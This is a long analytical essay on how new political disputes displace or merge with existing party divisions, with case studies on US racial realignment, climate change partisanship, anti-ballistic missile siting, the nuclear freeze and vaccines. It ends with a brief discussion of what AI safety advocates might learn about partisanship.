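The parties' voting records on racial issues began to shift in the Senate in 1959, after liberal Democrats replaced a number of liberal Northern Republicans in the 1958 elections. The public had not noticed by 1960. When asked which party was more likely to ensure fair treatment for Black Americans in jobs and housing, 22.7% named the Democrats, 21.3% named the Republicans and 55.9% saw no difference. That changed around 1964, the year of the Civil Rights Act, when the Republicans nominated Barry Goldwater, a senator who had voted against it. Racial liberals and conservatives, who had until then liked the two parties about equally, began to favour different ones, and Democrats and Republicans in the public moved apart on desegregation. Public opinion followed the Senate by about four years and the House by about two.

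This division arose only when voters both noticed a difference between the parties and cared about it. In Carmines and Stimson's statistical model, seeing the difference had no effect of its own once they controlled for how people felt about the parties. Many issues presumably never produce such a division, because most signals from politicians go unnoticed or stir little feeling.

The order of events suggests but does not prove that party leaders started the change. The data on the public come from 15 surveys, and the model assumes that nothing changed between elections. The civil-rights movement was also putting pressure on both politicians and voters. Carmines and Stimson thought it was probably impossible to say whether leaders or the public mattered more.

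They also could not tell whether the older conflict over welfare and the economy was fading as the one over race grew, because they measured opinion only on race. Answering that requires measuring opinion on several issues at once.

### Divisions that grew together

If new conflicts replace old ones, the gap between the parties on one set of issues should narrow as the gap on another widens. The political scientists Geoffrey Layman and Thomas Carsey tested this with a series of election surveys, comparing Democrats and Republicans on social welfare, race, and cultural questions such as abortion. They found that all three gaps had widened, a pattern they called conflict extension.

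*Party Polarization and Party Structuring of Policy Attitudes* (Layman and Carsey, 2002) used three panel studies, which interviewed the same people repeatedly, covering 1956–60, 1972–76 and 1992–96. When party leaders disagreed on an issue and people knew it, some changed party to fit their opinion, as theories of realignment had assumed, while others kept their party and changed their opinion.

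To see why this matters, suppose that 50 Left voters all want more welfare spending and 50 Right voters all want less. Half of each party's voters want to slow down a new technology. The Left party then comes out in favor of slowing it and the Right party against, so 25 voters in each party disagree with their own party. The table shows the gap between the parties, which is the percentage of Left voters who hold a view minus the percentage of Right voters who hold it.

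| What the 50 dissenters do | Gap on welfare | Gap on technology |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 0 |
| All change party | 0 | 100 |
| All change their minds about the technology | 100 | 100 |
| 20 change party (10 each way), 30 change their minds | 60 | 100 |

If all the dissenters change party, each party ends up evenly split on welfare, and the technology displaces welfare as the issue that divides the parties. If they all change their minds about the technology instead, the parties divide on it and still disagree about welfare as much as before. In that case the technology issue has been captured, because opinion on it now follows an older division, but it hasn't displaced welfare. Real parties never disagreed so completely about welfare, so the gap between them on welfare could also widen as people brought their opinions into line with their party's.

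A growing party gap on a new issue is poor evidence of displacement, because people may still be discussing the original question, with a party on each side. To show displacement, a researcher would also have to find that some other dispute had faded, or that people had stopped arguing about the original question.

On Schattschneider's view, party leaders should have resisted this accumulation, since each new firm stand can drive away supporters. Layman and colleagues argue that changes in how American parties choose candidates weakened the incentive to resist. Since the 1970s, presidential candidates have had to win primaries and caucuses in which committed activists have a lot of influence. Candidates are safest when every group of activists in the party can accept them, so they take firm positions on each group's issue. George McGovern courted the anti-war left for the Democratic nomination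 in 1972, and Ronald Reagan's supporters brought conservative evangelicals into Republican politics before the 1980 election.

Surveys of convention delegates from 1972 to 2004 showed the same widening across several issues. In a panel that followed delegates from 1992 to 2000, those most committed to their party were the most likely to bring their opinions into line with it. Layman and colleagues see only tentative evidence that activists led the wider public. Divisions also widened because white Southerners, who were conservative on race, culture and welfare, moved into the Republican party. *How our partisan loyalties are driving polarization* (Carsey and Layman, 2014) describes 40 years of growing division on all the major domestic issues.

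Schattschneider could answer that his rule applied only to inconsistent cleavages, and that the cleavages over race, abortion and welfare had become parallel. But race and abortion at first divided both parties, and lined up with the quarrel over welfare only after voters and politicians realigned. Whether two cleavages are compatible therefore depends partly on how people respond to them, so an observer can't determine it from the issues at the start, although the diagram's two fixed lines suggest otherwise.

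### Disputes that stay outside the parties

A new conflict may also neither replace the old one nor join it. The British political scientist Alan Ware attributed this to the parties in *Party* (1979), a chapter on what he called the "non-displacement" of conflict. People know about the disputes around them, such as a fight over a local development, but they need somebody to connect these disputes before they can see them as parts of a general division. Ware thought only politicians competing for office had a reason to give voters a simple and comprehensive picture of politics, and that they would not always do so. When they don't, citizens may have strong views but no way to express them by choosing between parties.

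If Ware is right, public discontent alone does not create a cleavage. Both parties can leave an old alignment in place for years after many voters have lost interest in it. But Ware's claim that nobody else has the incentive to supply such a picture looks too strong. The civil-rights movement gave Americans a general account of segregation while the parties were still internally divided over it, and the activists Layman and colleagues studied brought issues into the parties from outside. Ware's argument holds best where outsiders are weak or where party leaders firmly control nominations.

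### Class and globalisation in Western Europe

European party systems give less support to the idea that one cleavage drives out the rest. In *Cleavage Structures, Party Systems, and Voter Alignments*, Lipset and Rokkan (1967) traced these systems to four old conflicts: between the national centre and outlying regions, state and church, landowners and industrialists, and employers and workers. A country could have several of these conflicts at once. Church parties kept the loyalty of many churchgoing workers while socialist parties appealed to workers as a class.

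By the 1990s, researchers disagreed about what had happened to these divisions. Kriesi (1998), in *The transformation of cleavage politics*, describes three views: that the class cleavage had largely survived, that the old cleavages were declining with nothing to replace them, and that a new conflict had emerged over values such as personal autonomy. Kriesi argued that class had changed its form, with a new division opening inside the middle class. In Swiss, Dutch and German surveys, managers leaned right, while teachers, social workers and similar professionals leaned left.

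Later work examined the division that globalisation had created between people who gain from open borders and people who lose from them. Researchers call this the integration–demarcation cleavage. Grande and Kriesi (2012), in *The transformative power of globalization and the structure of political conflict*, report that politics in Austria, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland kept two dimensions from 1975 to 2002, one economic and one cultural. The new cleavage mainly changed what the cultural dimension was about, rather than adding a third dimension.

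So the new cleavage added to the economic conflict and, within the cultural one, displaced older questions. This also lends some support to Schattschneider's point about holding a side together. The losers from globalisation had such varied economic interests that no economic programme could easily unite them, and new populist right parties appealed to their cultural anxieties instead. The six countries are all rich, stable democracies, and Grande and Kriesi warn against generalising from them to the whole of Europe.

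### Limits on attention

A party can hold firm positions on welfare, race, abortion and a new technology at once, but it must still choose which to put at the top of its agenda. Lipset and Rokkan wrote that each country has a "hierarchy" of cleavages, whose order changes over time. Carmines and Stimson similarly argued that the public can follow only a tiny number of policy debates, so issues compete for its attention.

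In the example of 100 voters, suppose every voter has adopted their party's position on the technology, so all 50 Left voters want both more welfare and the technology slowed. If 45 of them care more about welfare, and their party has time for only one major bill, it will probably choose welfare. The technology bill then waits, although nobody has changed sides and the party still officially supports it. Schattschneider's claim about priorities still holds here, but his claim that old alignments must give way does not.

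Partisan division over an issue can grow even as attention to it falls. During the 1970s, race was no longer prominent on the American political agenda, yet ordinary Democrats and Republicans continued to move apart on it. Carmines and Stimson attributed this slower change largely to generational turnover, as new voters entered the electorate after the parties had already taken opposing sides on race.

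## How did climate change become a party issue in the United States?

Global warming first reached a mass audience in the United States in the summer of 1988, and for several years Democrats and Republicans responded similarly. The parties split over it during the 1990s, and it now divides them about as deeply as any issue in American politics, which makes it a clear case of capture. Researchers agree on most of the events but disagree about which ones caused the split.

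### From agreement to a party line

Republicans once had a strong record on the environment. President Nixon created the Environmental Protection Agency, and the Reagan administration played a leading role in creating the UN panel that summarises climate science. In 1988 the Senate unanimously approved the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer. That summer brought a severe drought, heat waves and major fires in Yellowstone, and the NASA scientist James Hansen announced that the greenhouse effect had arrived.

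In 1990, more than 70% of both Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to spend more on the environment, according to AI Impacts' *Was Partisanship Good for the Environmental Movement?* The survey question was about the environment in general, not climate. In 1992 the Senate approved the UN's climate convention without recording how individual senators voted. However, the convention set no binding limits on emissions, so senators risked little by supporting it.

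The first expensive proposal came in 1993, when the Clinton administration asked Congress for a tax on energy. The tax would also have covered nuclear and hydroelectric power, although they emit almost no carbon dioxide. One industry after another asked for an exemption, and Congress eventually settled for a small petrol tax. Supporting the energy tax hurt members of Congress in the 1994 elections, when Republicans won the House of Representatives for the first time in 40 years. Gun control and a well-organised national campaign also helped the Republicans.

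In 1997 the Senate declared unanimously that it would reject any climate treaty that restricted rich countries but not developing ones. Later that year the Clinton administration agreed to the Kyoto Protocol, which set such restrictions, but never submitted it to the Senate. Researchers who surveyed the public before and after the Kyoto debate found that overall opinion had not changed, but strong Democrats had moved towards the administration's policy and strong Republicans away from it.

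The gap has grown much wider since then. The table shows results from a March 2026 poll, reported in Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

| Gallup measure | Period | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warming is due more to human activity than to nature | 2001 | 72% | 52% | 20 points |
| | 2026 | 90% | 28% | 62 points |
| Worry "a great deal" about warming | 2009–16 average | 49% | 15% | 34 points |
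| | Average since 2017 | 69% | 11% | 58 points |

Only 6% of Republicans worried a great deal about climate change in 2026, the lowest figure Gallup has found. Other pollsters report a similar divide. *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found that 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans thought the Earth was warming mostly because of human activity. Pew's figures are lower than Gallup's, probably because Pew also let people answer that they were unsure or that there was no solid evidence of warming.

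Little of this shows in national totals. The share of all adults who blame human activity has stayed between 45% and 53% in every Pew survey since 2016. The figures also don't show how many people changed their minds, because Gallup questions a new sample for each poll. Some of the widening must come from voters who changed party and from the deaths of older Republicans who cared about the environment.

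Opinion on climate change also does not divide entirely along party lines. Among Republicans under 30, 48% think the federal government is doing too little about climate change, compared with 21% of those aged 50 and over. A majority of all Republicans (54%) still support American participation in international climate efforts.

### Organised opposition from industry

Cutting emissions substantially would have forced fossil-fuel companies to change their business or lose much of their market. In 1989 some of them joined manufacturers to found the Global Climate Coalition, which spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and political contributions. Conservative think tanks took money from the industry and published sceptical experts, who mostly argued that the science was uncertain and that action would damage the economy. *Climate Change Denial and Skepticism*, a literature review,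 traces this activity to conservative organisations and energy companies in the mid-twentieth century.

The industry had a clear motive and its campaign began just before the parties split, but conservative think tanks may have followed Republican politicians as much as they led them. The first sceptical publication from a major conservative think tank appeared in 1991, and most of the others took no public position until about 1996, after the Republicans had won Congress. The new majority invited similar numbers of sceptics and mainstream climate scientists to testify, and reporters began to cover the science as an open debate between two sides.

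The partisan gap kept growing after the coalition disbanded in 2001 and after the mainstream press largely stopped giving the two sides equal treatment in 2003 and 2004. Although some companies continued to promote doubt, the coalition's campaign explains the start of the division better than its later growth.

Money alone also doesn't explain why climate change divided the parties. Before the 1990s, fossil-fuel companies favored Republicans only slightly, and Democrats represented many coal and manufacturing districts. With allies in both parties, the industry could have produced a regional dispute instead, with members of Congress from Texas and West Virginia on the same side regardless of party.

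### Democratic voices and a Republican reaction

Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that Republicans became sceptical of climate change largely in reaction to Democrats. Most experiments on party cues test how people respond to their own party's leaders. Merkley and Stecula were instead interested in how people turn against something after hearing the other party's leaders support it.

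The paper "Party Cues in the News" combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism, annual from 1986 to 2014 and quarterly from 2001 to 2014. It then used automated text analysis of news coverage to track possible causes of scepticism, including statements by politicians. Cues from party leaders, especially Democrats, were associated with changes in scepticism, including among Republicans. An experiment with 3,000 Americans supported the idea that these cues affect scepticism.

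Neither half of the evidence is decisive. Democratic politicians may speak about climate more when Republicans are already attacking their policies, which would produce the same association without any backlash. The experiment can separate cause from effect, but its participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. By 2020, almost all of them would also have known where the parties stood.

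Changes in news coverage fit the explanation well. In *Politicization and Polarization in Climate Change News Content, 1985-2017*, Chinn, Hart and Soroka (2020) used computer-assisted analysis to study climate articles from major American newspapers (11, according to the University of Michigan's *Polarization of climate change news is no hoax*). Over time, politicians appeared more often and scientists less often, and the language of the two parties diverged. A reader who would often have learned about warming from a scientist in 1988 was more likely, twenty years later, to learn what Democrats and Republicans thought of it.

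In *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, Tesler (2017) compared conservatives' views of climate change with their views of evolution. If they doubted climate science because they distrusted scientists in general, or because they had thought less about the subject, they should doubt evolution for the same reasons. Tesler found that conservatives who followed the news more closely were more sceptical about climate change, but that following the news had no influence on their views of evolution. Their doubts about climate change also varied with the amount of partisan argument they encountered, in comparisons between years, countries and experimental groups.

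In two polls in swing states in 2011, Democrats and Republicans who knew little about climate change had similar views. Greater knowledge went with more concern among Democrats and less among Republicans. People who follow the subject closely also hear more about it from politicians, so politicians' messages may explain the wider partisan gap among them.

This is stronger evidence for the influence of politicians in general than for a reaction against Democrats, because conservatives listening to Republican leaders would explain Tesler's result equally well. Neither study explains why Democratic politicians became the main public advocates of climate policy.

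### General polarisation

Climate change might have divided the parties no matter who had spoken for it. American parties were moving apart on welfare, race and cultural questions at the same time, and a new issue that involved taxes and regulation fit easily into their existing argument about the size of government. Republican voters were also more likely to live and work where the economy depended on fossil fuels. Once the parties had taken sides, fewer and fewer of their members dissented. In the House, the two parties' voting records on climate were already far apart in 2007 and further apart by 2021.

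Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, which focuses mainly on the future of artificial intelligence, thinks this explanation is too general. In 2024 he wrote a report on why environmentalism became partisan, and AI Impacts' *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan* sets out the report's comparisons with other issues and countries.

In a 2023 Gallup poll of 24 issues, the parties were most divided, by equal margins, over whether to put environmental protection ahead of energy development and whether government is responsible for healthcare. Three of the five most divisive issues concerned the environment. When Pew asked the same year which of 21 policies should be a top priority, the parties differed by 47 points on the environment and 46 on climate change, about ten points more than on any other policy. General polarisation can explain why the parties disagree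 about climate change, but something else must have made the gap so wide.

In a Pew survey of 17 advanced economies in 2021, the difference between left and right on climate change was almost twice as large in the United States as in any other country. There was no significant difference in Britain, France, Spain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan or Singapore, although French and South Korean politics are bitterly partisan on other subjects. AI Impacts found no correlation between a country's level of partisan conflict and its division over climate across the 14 countries with data on both.

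These comparisons are good evidence that some countries can avoid a party split, but weaker evidence that the United States could have. The survey asked people whether they would change how they lived and worked to reduce the effects of climate change, not whether they supported a carbon tax. Most of the seven countries without a split also produce very little oil, gas or coal, so they had no large domestic industry to oppose climate policy. This supports the explanation based on industry opposition as much as it weakens the one based on polarisation.

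The timing is also hard to explain by ideology alone. Republicans under Reagan already wanted lower taxes and less regulation in the 1980s, yet the gap between them and Democrats on environmental spending was closing. The ideology probably mattered only when someone proposed an expensive policy that conflicted with it.

### The choice of allies

Heninger's own explanation in *Environmentalism's Partisanship* focuses on decisions by particular people. In this account, climate scientists and environmentalists sought allies among Democratic politicians in the 1980s and early 1990s and neglected Republicans who were still receptive. This neglect and the badly designed proposals that followed gave fossil-fuel companies a chance to ally with the Republicans.

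The central figure was Al Gore, who had studied climate science as an undergraduate and led House hearings against Reagan's cuts to climate research, some of which Congress reversed. When Gore ran for vice president in 1992, environmental organisations such as the Sierra Club, which had mostly stayed out of party contests, endorsed the Democratic ticket. The Clinton administration then pursued an energy tax and the Kyoto Protocol. After Gore released the documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* in 2006, Democratic activism increased and Republicans became more sceptical, but overall opinion did not change.

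A critical reader who reviewed the report as if for an academic conference recommended rejecting it, mainly because of its method. The report lists possible explanations, rejects all but one, and concludes that the remaining one is correct. This works only if the list is complete and every rejection is sound. The reviewer also found little evidence that the movement's own choices made a difference, since Gore and Clinton were politicians with their own aims. There was also little evidence, in the reviewer's view, that congressional Republicans would have welcomed an approach. The report doesn't say which Republican could have played Gore's part or what an alliance would have achieved.

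The reviewer suggested that, alternatively, environmentalists and fossil-fuel companies may have had interests that no alliance could reconcile, and that both were powerful enough to find a party to represent them. In this account, the conflict began in the 1990s because governments first proposed policies then that would seriously reduce the companies' profits.

This alternative fits the dates at least as well as Heninger's account. Ozone policy also supports it, because industry helped find a solution and the treaty kept the support of both parties. Later Republican support for climate policy counts against the idea that the movement merely lacked friends on the right. In the 2000s Senator John McCain co-sponsored a national cap-and-trade bill, which would have limited emissions and let companies trade permits, and Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger introduced a similar system in California.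 McCain became the Republican nominee for president in 2008, yet the party kept moving away from his position on climate. Defenders of Heninger's view can reply that the alliances of the 1990s had already settled the matter.

These explanations complement each other. A clash of economic interests made strong opposition likely. Gore's prominence and the movement's ties to Democrats help to explain why the opposition became concentrated in the Republican party, and party cues could then spread the division among voters. General polarisation made the division hard to reverse. The case that organised opposition and party cues contributed seems solid. The claim that different alliances would have prevented the split is a plausible guess.

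### Did the party split help or hurt climate policy?

Heninger also concludes that partisanship did not bring environmentalists more support or more legislation. AI Impacts notes that Republicans turned against environmental spending after 1990 while Democrats' support stayed roughly constant, so total support fell. Four Gallup questions about global warming showed broadly flat support from 2001 to 2021. Partisanship did not reliably attract attention either. Mentions of acid rain, deforestation and the ozone layer in books peaked in the early 1990s, although mentions of climate change began to grow again in the mid-2000s.

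Heninger counted the major environmental laws passed in each presidential term, using lists from the Congressional Research Service and the Library of Congress and adding important amendments and earlier versions from Wikipedia. Congress passed far more laws from the 1960s to the 1980s than in the decades before or after. The Senate also approved four environmental treaties unanimously in the 1970s and 1980s, but never ratified four others that the United States signed between 1989 and 2001. Presidents partly made up for this with executive action, which their successors cancelled. Obama joined the Paris Agreement on emissions, Trump withdrew from it, and Biden rejoined.

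The count omits the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, the most important climate law the United States has passed. One of the count's two main lists dates from 2013 and covers laws that the EPA administers. The count also weights every law equally, so a huge law would add no more to the total than a modest amendment.

Partisanship did a good deal to help the 2022 act pass. In 2009 Democrats controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress but failed to pass a national cap-and-trade system. More than one in six House Democrats voted against the bill, which passed the House only with Republican votes and died in the Senate the following year. By 2022 Democratic voters cared more about climate, the party held fewer seats in places that depended on fossil fuels, and Democrats who broke with the party had more to lose. The Senate was split 50–50, so the party needed all its senators, including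 Joe Manchin of West Virginia, a coal state. Manchin won concessions, and the bill passed on party lines through a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority.

But the next Republican government had little reason to keep the act. In July 2025, without a single Democratic vote, Republicans passed a tax and spending law that ended the act's tax credits for electric cars that September and phased out those for wind and solar power early. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) describes a quick reversal of Biden-era and older policies on clean technology and emissions. Kennedy and Pula write that the administration has also left international climate agreements and weakened fuel-efficiency standards and limits on power-plant emissions. It has also moved against the EPA's "endangerment finding", which allows the federal government to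 regulate carbon emissions as a pollutant, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Global warming a vital issue in voting decisions*.

Local jobs and investment gave Republicans some reason to protect the clean-power credits, but this was not enough to save the credits once the national parties had taken sides. Iowa, Kansas, Oklahoma and Texas, all solidly Republican, had 38% of the country's operating clean-power capacity in the early 2020s, and in 2021 Texas added more than two and a half times as much wind and solar power as California.

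Heninger's conclusion about law is therefore partly wrong, though part of it holds up well. A party that had adopted the cause passed a larger climate law than two decades of attempts at bipartisan agreement had produced, but much of it lasted less than three years. Wind farms and factories that companies built in the meantime still exist, so the act had some lasting effect. It is hard to judge whether a weaker bipartisan law would have achieved more. In the 1990s the Senate approved a convention without binding limits, then unanimously rejected the terms of a treaty that had them.

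The conclusion about opinion is also out of date. Gallup found that 44% of Americans worried a great deal about global warming in 2026, close to the record of 46% and up from the low or middle 30s in most years from 2009 to 2016. Concern grew even outside the party that had adopted the issue. An average of 45% of independents have worried a great deal since 2017, compared with 29% before, which accounts for part of the rise. Some of them may be reacting against Trump's policies.

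Some policies also escape the party divide if politicians don't present them as climate policy. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, committed billions of dollars to wetlands and flood protection while blocking measures to cut emissions and avoiding any mention of climate change. This spending may help people whose houses flood, but it does nothing about the cause of the warming.

### Popular first, partisan later

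Millions of Americans heard about global warming in 1988, but a large party split did not appear until almost a decade later. A growing audience was therefore not enough to make climate change a party issue. In the intervening years, politicians proposed costly policies, an industry organised against them, and one party's leaders became the best-known advocates of those policies.

The delay also makes early agreement between the parties a poor guide to an issue's future. A poll in 1990 would have given environmentalists good reason to think they had persuaded both parties. But pollsters had mostly asked people about a goal that did not yet have a cost attached and was not yet associated with either party.

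Writers on AI safety often cite climate change as a warning about partisanship. AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* urges other movements to avoid becoming as partisan as environmentalism. Some writers go further and argue that climate campaigners had as universal a message as possible, but it failed to protect them because their opponents had a financial interest in making the issue partisan. These writers want AI safety advocates to cultivate champions in both parties and avoid sharing opinions on unrelated subjects, from housing to the Middle East. Others prefer the example of the ozone treaty and recommend presenting AI safety as a technical problem and involving companies early.

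Some in the movement object to this advice, arguing that AI safety has already lost its natural allies on the left by trying to stay acceptable to the right. Those allies distrust powerful companies and might have made researchers more wary of joining those companies. The 2022 act lends some support to this objection, since a committed party can pass laws that a polite consensus can't.

A more basic difficulty is that climate is a single, unusual case. Climate policy threatened the income of an established industry whose workers were concentrated in particular states, many of them already leaning Republican. When AI safety first became a public question, the companies it concerned were still small or earned most of their money from something else. That difference has shrunk as AI has become a large business with much to lose from regulation. The geographical difference is more durable, because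 AI has no equivalent of the coalfields, where a whole region's voters depend on one product and expect their party to defend it.

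## What happened when missile defence, the nuclear freeze and vaccines reached the public?

People who join a dispute late can help or harm its original aim. They help if giving them what they want would also advance that aim, or if they come to support it for its own sake. The new conflict displaces the aim if the government can satisfy the newcomers without reducing the original danger. Disputes over missile defence, the nuclear arms race and a cancer vaccine all spread from specialists to the American public, with different results.

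### Missiles near the suburbs

An anti-ballistic missile is meant to destroy an incoming nuclear missile. From the late 1950s the US Army pushed to build a system of them, but the scientists who advised successive presidents opposed it. They thought an attacker could get past the system with decoys or extra warheads. They also expected the Soviet Union to respond by building more missiles, which would leave both countries poorer and no safer.

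In 1967 nearly everyone who had served as a presidential science adviser or as the Pentagon's head of research told President Johnson this. Only the current head of research disagreed. That September Richard Nixon, preparing to run for president, threatened to make missile defence an election issue. Four days later the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, announced a "light" system called Sentinel, supposedly meant to stop a future Chinese attack. *The ABM*, a 1969 Time report, repeated the joke that Sentinel was really a defence against Republicans.

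After losing inside the government, some of the advisers took their case to Congress and the public. The best known was Hans Bethe, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, who set out the technical argument in *Scientific American* in March 1968. But until that autumn the opposition was mostly scientists and academics, according to *Safeguard*, the Historic American Engineering Record's history of the system.

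The Army then widened the dispute by accident. In the second half of 1968 it told Congress that it was acquiring land for missile sites near Boston, Chicago and Seattle. The long-range Spartan missiles would carry hydrogen warheads, and people who had ignored a decade of argument about strategy did not want the warheads near their homes. According to GlobalSecurity's *Sharpners Pond*, more than 1,000 people came through a blizzard to an Army meeting at a high school outside Boston on 29 January 1969 and heckled the general.

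Members of Congress from the affected cities disagreed about what they were opposing. The House Committee on Appropriations' *Sentinel Anti-Ballistic Missile System* (1969), the transcript of a hearing held two weeks before the Boston meeting, records Thomas Pelly of Washington state objecting to the proposed site on Bainbridge Island but not to Sentinel itself. The island was a growing suburb of Seattle with expensive land and little spare water. More than 3,000 people had reportedly signed a petition against the site, and Pelly suggested several other sites in the same county.

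Sidney Yates of Chicago had voted against Sentinel the year before, and quoted Bethe on how easily China could defeat it. But he also said he would be "much more inclined" to support it if the Army moved the missiles away from cities. Roman Pucinski, whose Chicago district the missiles were meant to protect, wanted the system built as soon as possible. On this evidence, the government had a good chance of ending much of the opposition by choosing different sites.

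### What the move to North Dakota changed

In February 1969, soon after Nixon took office, the Pentagon stopped work on the missile defence sites. On 14 March he announced a revised system called Safeguard, which used basically the same equipment but placed the sites away from the cities. Its main task was now to protect American missiles in their silos, and the first sites would be in places like North Dakota.

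Opposition to missile defence continued after Safeguard replaced Sentinel. Earlier attempts to block Sentinel in the Senate had failed by clear margins, but in August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 over Safeguard, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in its favour. In Fargo, North Dakota, several hundred people met and declared that fallout over wheat fields was no more acceptable than fallout over cities.

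People near the new sites grew more favourable to the project once construction brought money. The Historic American Engineering Record cites a 1974 survey in which four out of five respondents thought the project had been good for the area overall. The national argument therefore no longer depended on local residents.

In *Advice and Dissent*, Primack and von Hippel (1974) examined the missile defence dispute and several others over technology, and found that scientists' public activity had influenced the outcomes far more than their confidential advice. In the chapter *When Outsiders Can Be Effective*, they argue that fear of "bombs in the backyard" put missile defence on the front pages and led Congress to re-examine the whole programme. They describe the same sequence for a planned supersonic airliner. Its sonic boom would have annoyed people along a path about 50 miles wide, so the government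 promised not to fly it over the United States. Congress still ended its funding in 1971.

Primack and von Hippel chose disputes that had already become national controversies, so their cases don't show how often a local protest ends when the government moves a project. They also note that the timing was good for critics of the Pentagon, because the Vietnam War and the rising cost of unreliable weapons had damaged public trust in the military.

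Moving the sites away from the cities, as the residents wanted, also gave the scientists part of what they had asked for. Sentinel's short-range interceptors, called Sprints, had to be close to whatever they defended. With the first sites near cities, the Army could add Sprints later and build a much heavier defence. Time noted that moving the sites would reduce the opposition but deprive the cities of this second line of defence. The scientists thought a heavy defence of cities was the kind most likely to provoke a Soviet build-up, though Bethe was willing to accept Sprints around missile silos. Nixon, in announcing Safeguard, also rejected a defence of the population against Soviet attack because it would start an arms race.

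According to *Advice and Dissent*, critics still chose to shift the debate somewhat from the arms race to whether the system would work, apparently because they thought technical objections would appeal to members of Congress of all political views. The evidence also supported those objections. The new defence secretary offered a list of independent experts who favoured Safeguard, but none of the three who testified tried to rebut the technical case.

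The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky noticed in *The Politics of ABM* that supporters of missile defence, who had usually believed in deterring attack by threatening retaliation, began to question that doctrine. Their opponents on the left, who had been sceptical of deterrence, now defended it. Some people presumably chose their theory of nuclear war to fit the side they had taken on missile defence.

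In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited each country to two missile defence sites, one protecting its capital and one protecting a missile field. Nixon had wanted 12 sites. According to the National Security Archive, strong opposition in Congress, supported by influential scientists, helped force the administration to change its plans. The U.S. Army's *Senate ratifies ABM Treaty* reports that the administration also dropped the site allowed around Washington because it met so much resistance.

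Crediting suburban opponents with the treaty would overstate their role. *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice* (Doty, 1972) describes the public debate of 1969 as unparalleled for a weapon but muted by the spring of 1972, while people waited for the result of the arms talks. The treaty also depended on Soviet leaders accepting that defences could be dangerous, an idea that American arms-control specialists had spent years explaining to them. Defenders of Safeguard could add that narrowly winning the Senate vote gave Nixon something to trade. Still, the local conflict advanced the strategic debate more than it displaced it, by giving the scientists an audience and many more allies in Congress. Enough of those allies stayed after the missiles had moved.

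### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The historian Lawrence Wittner writes in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that the proposal won over nearly all peace groups, mainstream religious, professional and labour organisations, and most of the public. Unlike the critics of Sentinel, Forsberg set out to reach a mass audience, and her demand was short enough to print on a ballot paper.

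The freeze began as a cross-cutting issue. In November 1980 most cities and towns in western Massachusetts voted for Ronald Reagan, who had promised a military build-up. The same electorate voted for a freeze, as a speaker in WGBH's *Nuclear Freeze at the Local Level* recalls. Support then grew quickly, partly because Reagan administration officials talked about fighting and winning a nuclear war. In June 1982 as many as a million people demonstrated in New York, and that autumn voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states that held referendums on it.

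Congress was harder to win over. In August 1982 the House voted 204 to 202 for a rival resolution that put arms reductions ahead of a freeze. The House passed the freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 to 149, but only after adding a clause to end any freeze that did not lead to reductions within a set time. Later that month it released money for the MX, a new long-range nuclear missile. Many members of Congress had found a way to please voters who wanted a freeze without stopping any weapons. The Senate rejected the freeze in October.

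Reagan offered the public other answers to the same fear. He argued that a freeze would preserve a Soviet advantage and remove any reason for the Soviet Union to negotiate, and in June 1982 his administration opened talks on reducing long-range weapons. Many religious groups supported the freeze, so the White House also used abortion and similar issues to try to split them from the rest of the coalition. It is unclear how many supporters this drew away.

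On 23 March 1983 Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for a shield against nuclear missiles that critics called Star Wars. The announcement surprised some of his own staff, according to *The SDI*, Angela Santese's chapter on the challenge the initiative posed to the freeze movement. Until then, voters who feared nuclear war and disliked the arms race had one popular proposal to support, the nuclear freeze. Now the president was promising to make nuclear weapons obsolete without the United States having to trust the Soviet Union. Scientists who wanted to talk about stopping the arms race had to explain again why a missile shield might not work and might make the race worse.

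Reagan's missile defence plan kept the debate on nuclear war but changed the choice from whether to stop building weapons to how best to escape the threat from them. Reagan could therefore agree with the public about the danger and still oppose the freeze. This is close to Riker's heresthetics, except that Reagan was also trying to persuade people.

Historians disagree about whether the freeze lost. The case for defeat is that neither government adopted the proposal, the Democrats put it in their 1984 platform and lost 49 states, and the movement declined. The Nation's *How We Ended the Cold War* reports that the American right credits Reagan's military build-up and tough talk with winning the Cold War, but the article points to evidence that popular movements can bring about change.

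Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement* finds signs that the movement influenced the Reagan administration's handling of missiles in Europe as early as 1981. Some conservatives at the time thought it had far too much influence. Terry Dolan, who ran a conservative campaign group, complained that "the 'peace' movement has co-opted the administration." Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* calls this exaggerated, since Reagan and his officials fought hard against the freeze. Another interpretation is that the movement's success hurt it, because its popularity attracted politicians who wanted its supporters' votes and diluted its demand.

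The timing gives some support to the idea that the administration absorbed part of the freeze. Reagan's language had become noticeably more conciliatory by January 1984, more than a year before Mikhail Gorbachev took power in Moscow, so Gorbachev can't have caused that change. The large agreements came after he took power, with a 1987 treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles and a 1991 treaty that cut long-range weapons. These reductions went further than a freeze, although American nuclear tests continued until 1992. The freeze failed as a policy, but there was a great deal of progress towards the aim of making nuclear war less likely. The movement probably deserves some of the credit, though nobody has a good way to measure how much.

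### Two similar vaccines

Human papillomavirus (HPV) and hepatitis B are both sexually transmitted viruses that can cause cancer. American states added the hepatitis B vaccine to their school requirements with little argument, but the HPV vaccine became a national controversy. Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studied how group loyalties affect people's judgement of risk, attributes the difference to how each vaccine reached the public (*A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines*, 2013).

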